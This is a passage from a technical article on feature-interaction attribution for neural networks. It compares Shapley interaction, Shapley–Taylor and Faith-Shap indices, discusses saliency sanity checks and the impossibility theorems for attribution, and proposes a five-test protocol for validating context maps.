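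- Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, also keep efficiency and choose the scores that best predict the masked outputs when added together.

The three indices give different results for the *four-way AND*, which outputs 1 only when all four of its features are present. In this function, a pair's effect is 1 when both of the other two features are present and 0 otherwise. The middle column shows the weight each index gives to contexts with 0, 1 and 2 other features.

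| Index | Weight by context size | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum of all ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10, 4/10, 3/10 | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 |

For pairs, the indices give different values only because they weight context sizes differently. The Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to small contexts, using the same weights as the decomposition of the output by context size. Faith-Shap gives more weight to medium-sized contexts, and this emphasis increases with the number of features.

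The indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. Suppose a model with three features, i, j and k, outputs 0 when at most one is present, 1 when two are present and 1/2 when all three are. The interaction between i and j is +1 without k and −3/2 with it. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give −1/4 overall, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives +1/6. The original context map keeps only contexts where the interaction has the same sign as the overall value, so it would keep the context with k under the first two indices and the one without k under the third.

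Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index exaggerates interactions and can give them signs that seem wrong. In the four-way AND, its scores and the Shapley values together add up to three times the output. Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index favours the largest groups over smaller ones, as the zeros for single features show. Both objections are fair, but they concern how to divide the output. For someone interested in context, publishing I^(m), the average at each context size, is better, and readers can calculate all three pair scores from it.

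### Would an untrained network give the same picture?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for attribution maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the edges in an image, but they can't show what the network has learnt.

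Maps based on masking depend only on the network's outputs, so they should change when the weights are randomised. But some of their patterns come from the arithmetic and would remain, such as the nearly uniform brightness of maps for very large contexts. The dip in J^(m) might also remain, since a table of random numbers produces one too. Randomising the weights would therefore test the interpretation of these displays more than the displays themselves.

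Two replies limit what the test can prove. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original results may be due to the choice of tasks. If an image contains only one object, for example, it may be correct for very different networks to respond to the same area. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative, noisy maps can easily score well. They also found that strongly active parts of a network tend to stay influential after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly.

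### What no score can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) sets a more general limit on methods that are linear and whose scores add up to the change in output, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. If the model comes from a rich enough class of functions, these scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes in a feature.

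Neither context map strictly meets these conditions, because the original uses absolute values and the contrast map's scores need not add up. A contrast map with Shapley weights would meet them if the conditions were applied to the pair effect instead of the output. All three versions share the problem. For example, the functions x₁·x₂·x₃ and x₁·x₂·g(x₃), where g is 0 at 0, 2 at 0.9 and 1 at 1, have the same masked outputs and therefore the same maps. But lowering x₃ from 1 to 0.9 weakens the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in the first function and doubles it in the second.

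The maps can still be useful despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model many times can answer a specific question better than a general attribution method. A contrast map summarises such runs to answer one question: how masking a patch affects the pair on average. It shouldn't be used to predict what happens if the patch becomes slightly darker or moves to one side.

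### A test protocol

Researchers could check a display of context with five tests.

1. **Plant a context.** Start with functions whose context is known, including one where a feature strengthens the pair, one where a feature weakens it, one where any of five features is enough, and one where context makes no difference. Then train a network on images in which two coloured squares determine the category only if a third mark is present. The map should highlight the mark. Before blaming the map for a failure, check from the masked outputs that the network has learnt the rule. In Oh's tests, his method recovered interactions exactly on the true functions, but even specialised indices found only 91% to 95% of the top pairs correctly on trained models.
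2. **Repeat the sampling.** Make at least five maps of the same pair from independent samples. Publish the correlation between them, and colour only the patches that differ from the neutral level by more than chance can explain.
3. **Change the filling.** Repeat the map with average values, a blurred image and patches from other photographs. If a patch strengthens the interaction with one filling and weakens it with another, the map should mark it as uncertain.
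4. **Remove the displayed context.** Draw new contexts, mask the ten patches that supposedly strengthen the interaction most, and measure how far the pair effect falls. For comparison, mask ten random patches at similar distances from the pair. It is important to remove the ten together, because removing them one at a time would miss redundant patches. Using a different filling from the one behind the map makes the test harder to pass by accident.
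5. **Randomise the weights.** Make the same map for an untrained network, and for one trained on images with shuffled labels. Any pattern that also appears there is not evidence of what the original network learnt about the categories.

With 1,000 contexts per map, five repetitions and three fillings, the second and third tests together take 60,000 runs of the network for one pair. That is practical for a small image classifier, but for a large language model, SPEX would need fewer runs to search a 1,000-word prompt for all its interactions.
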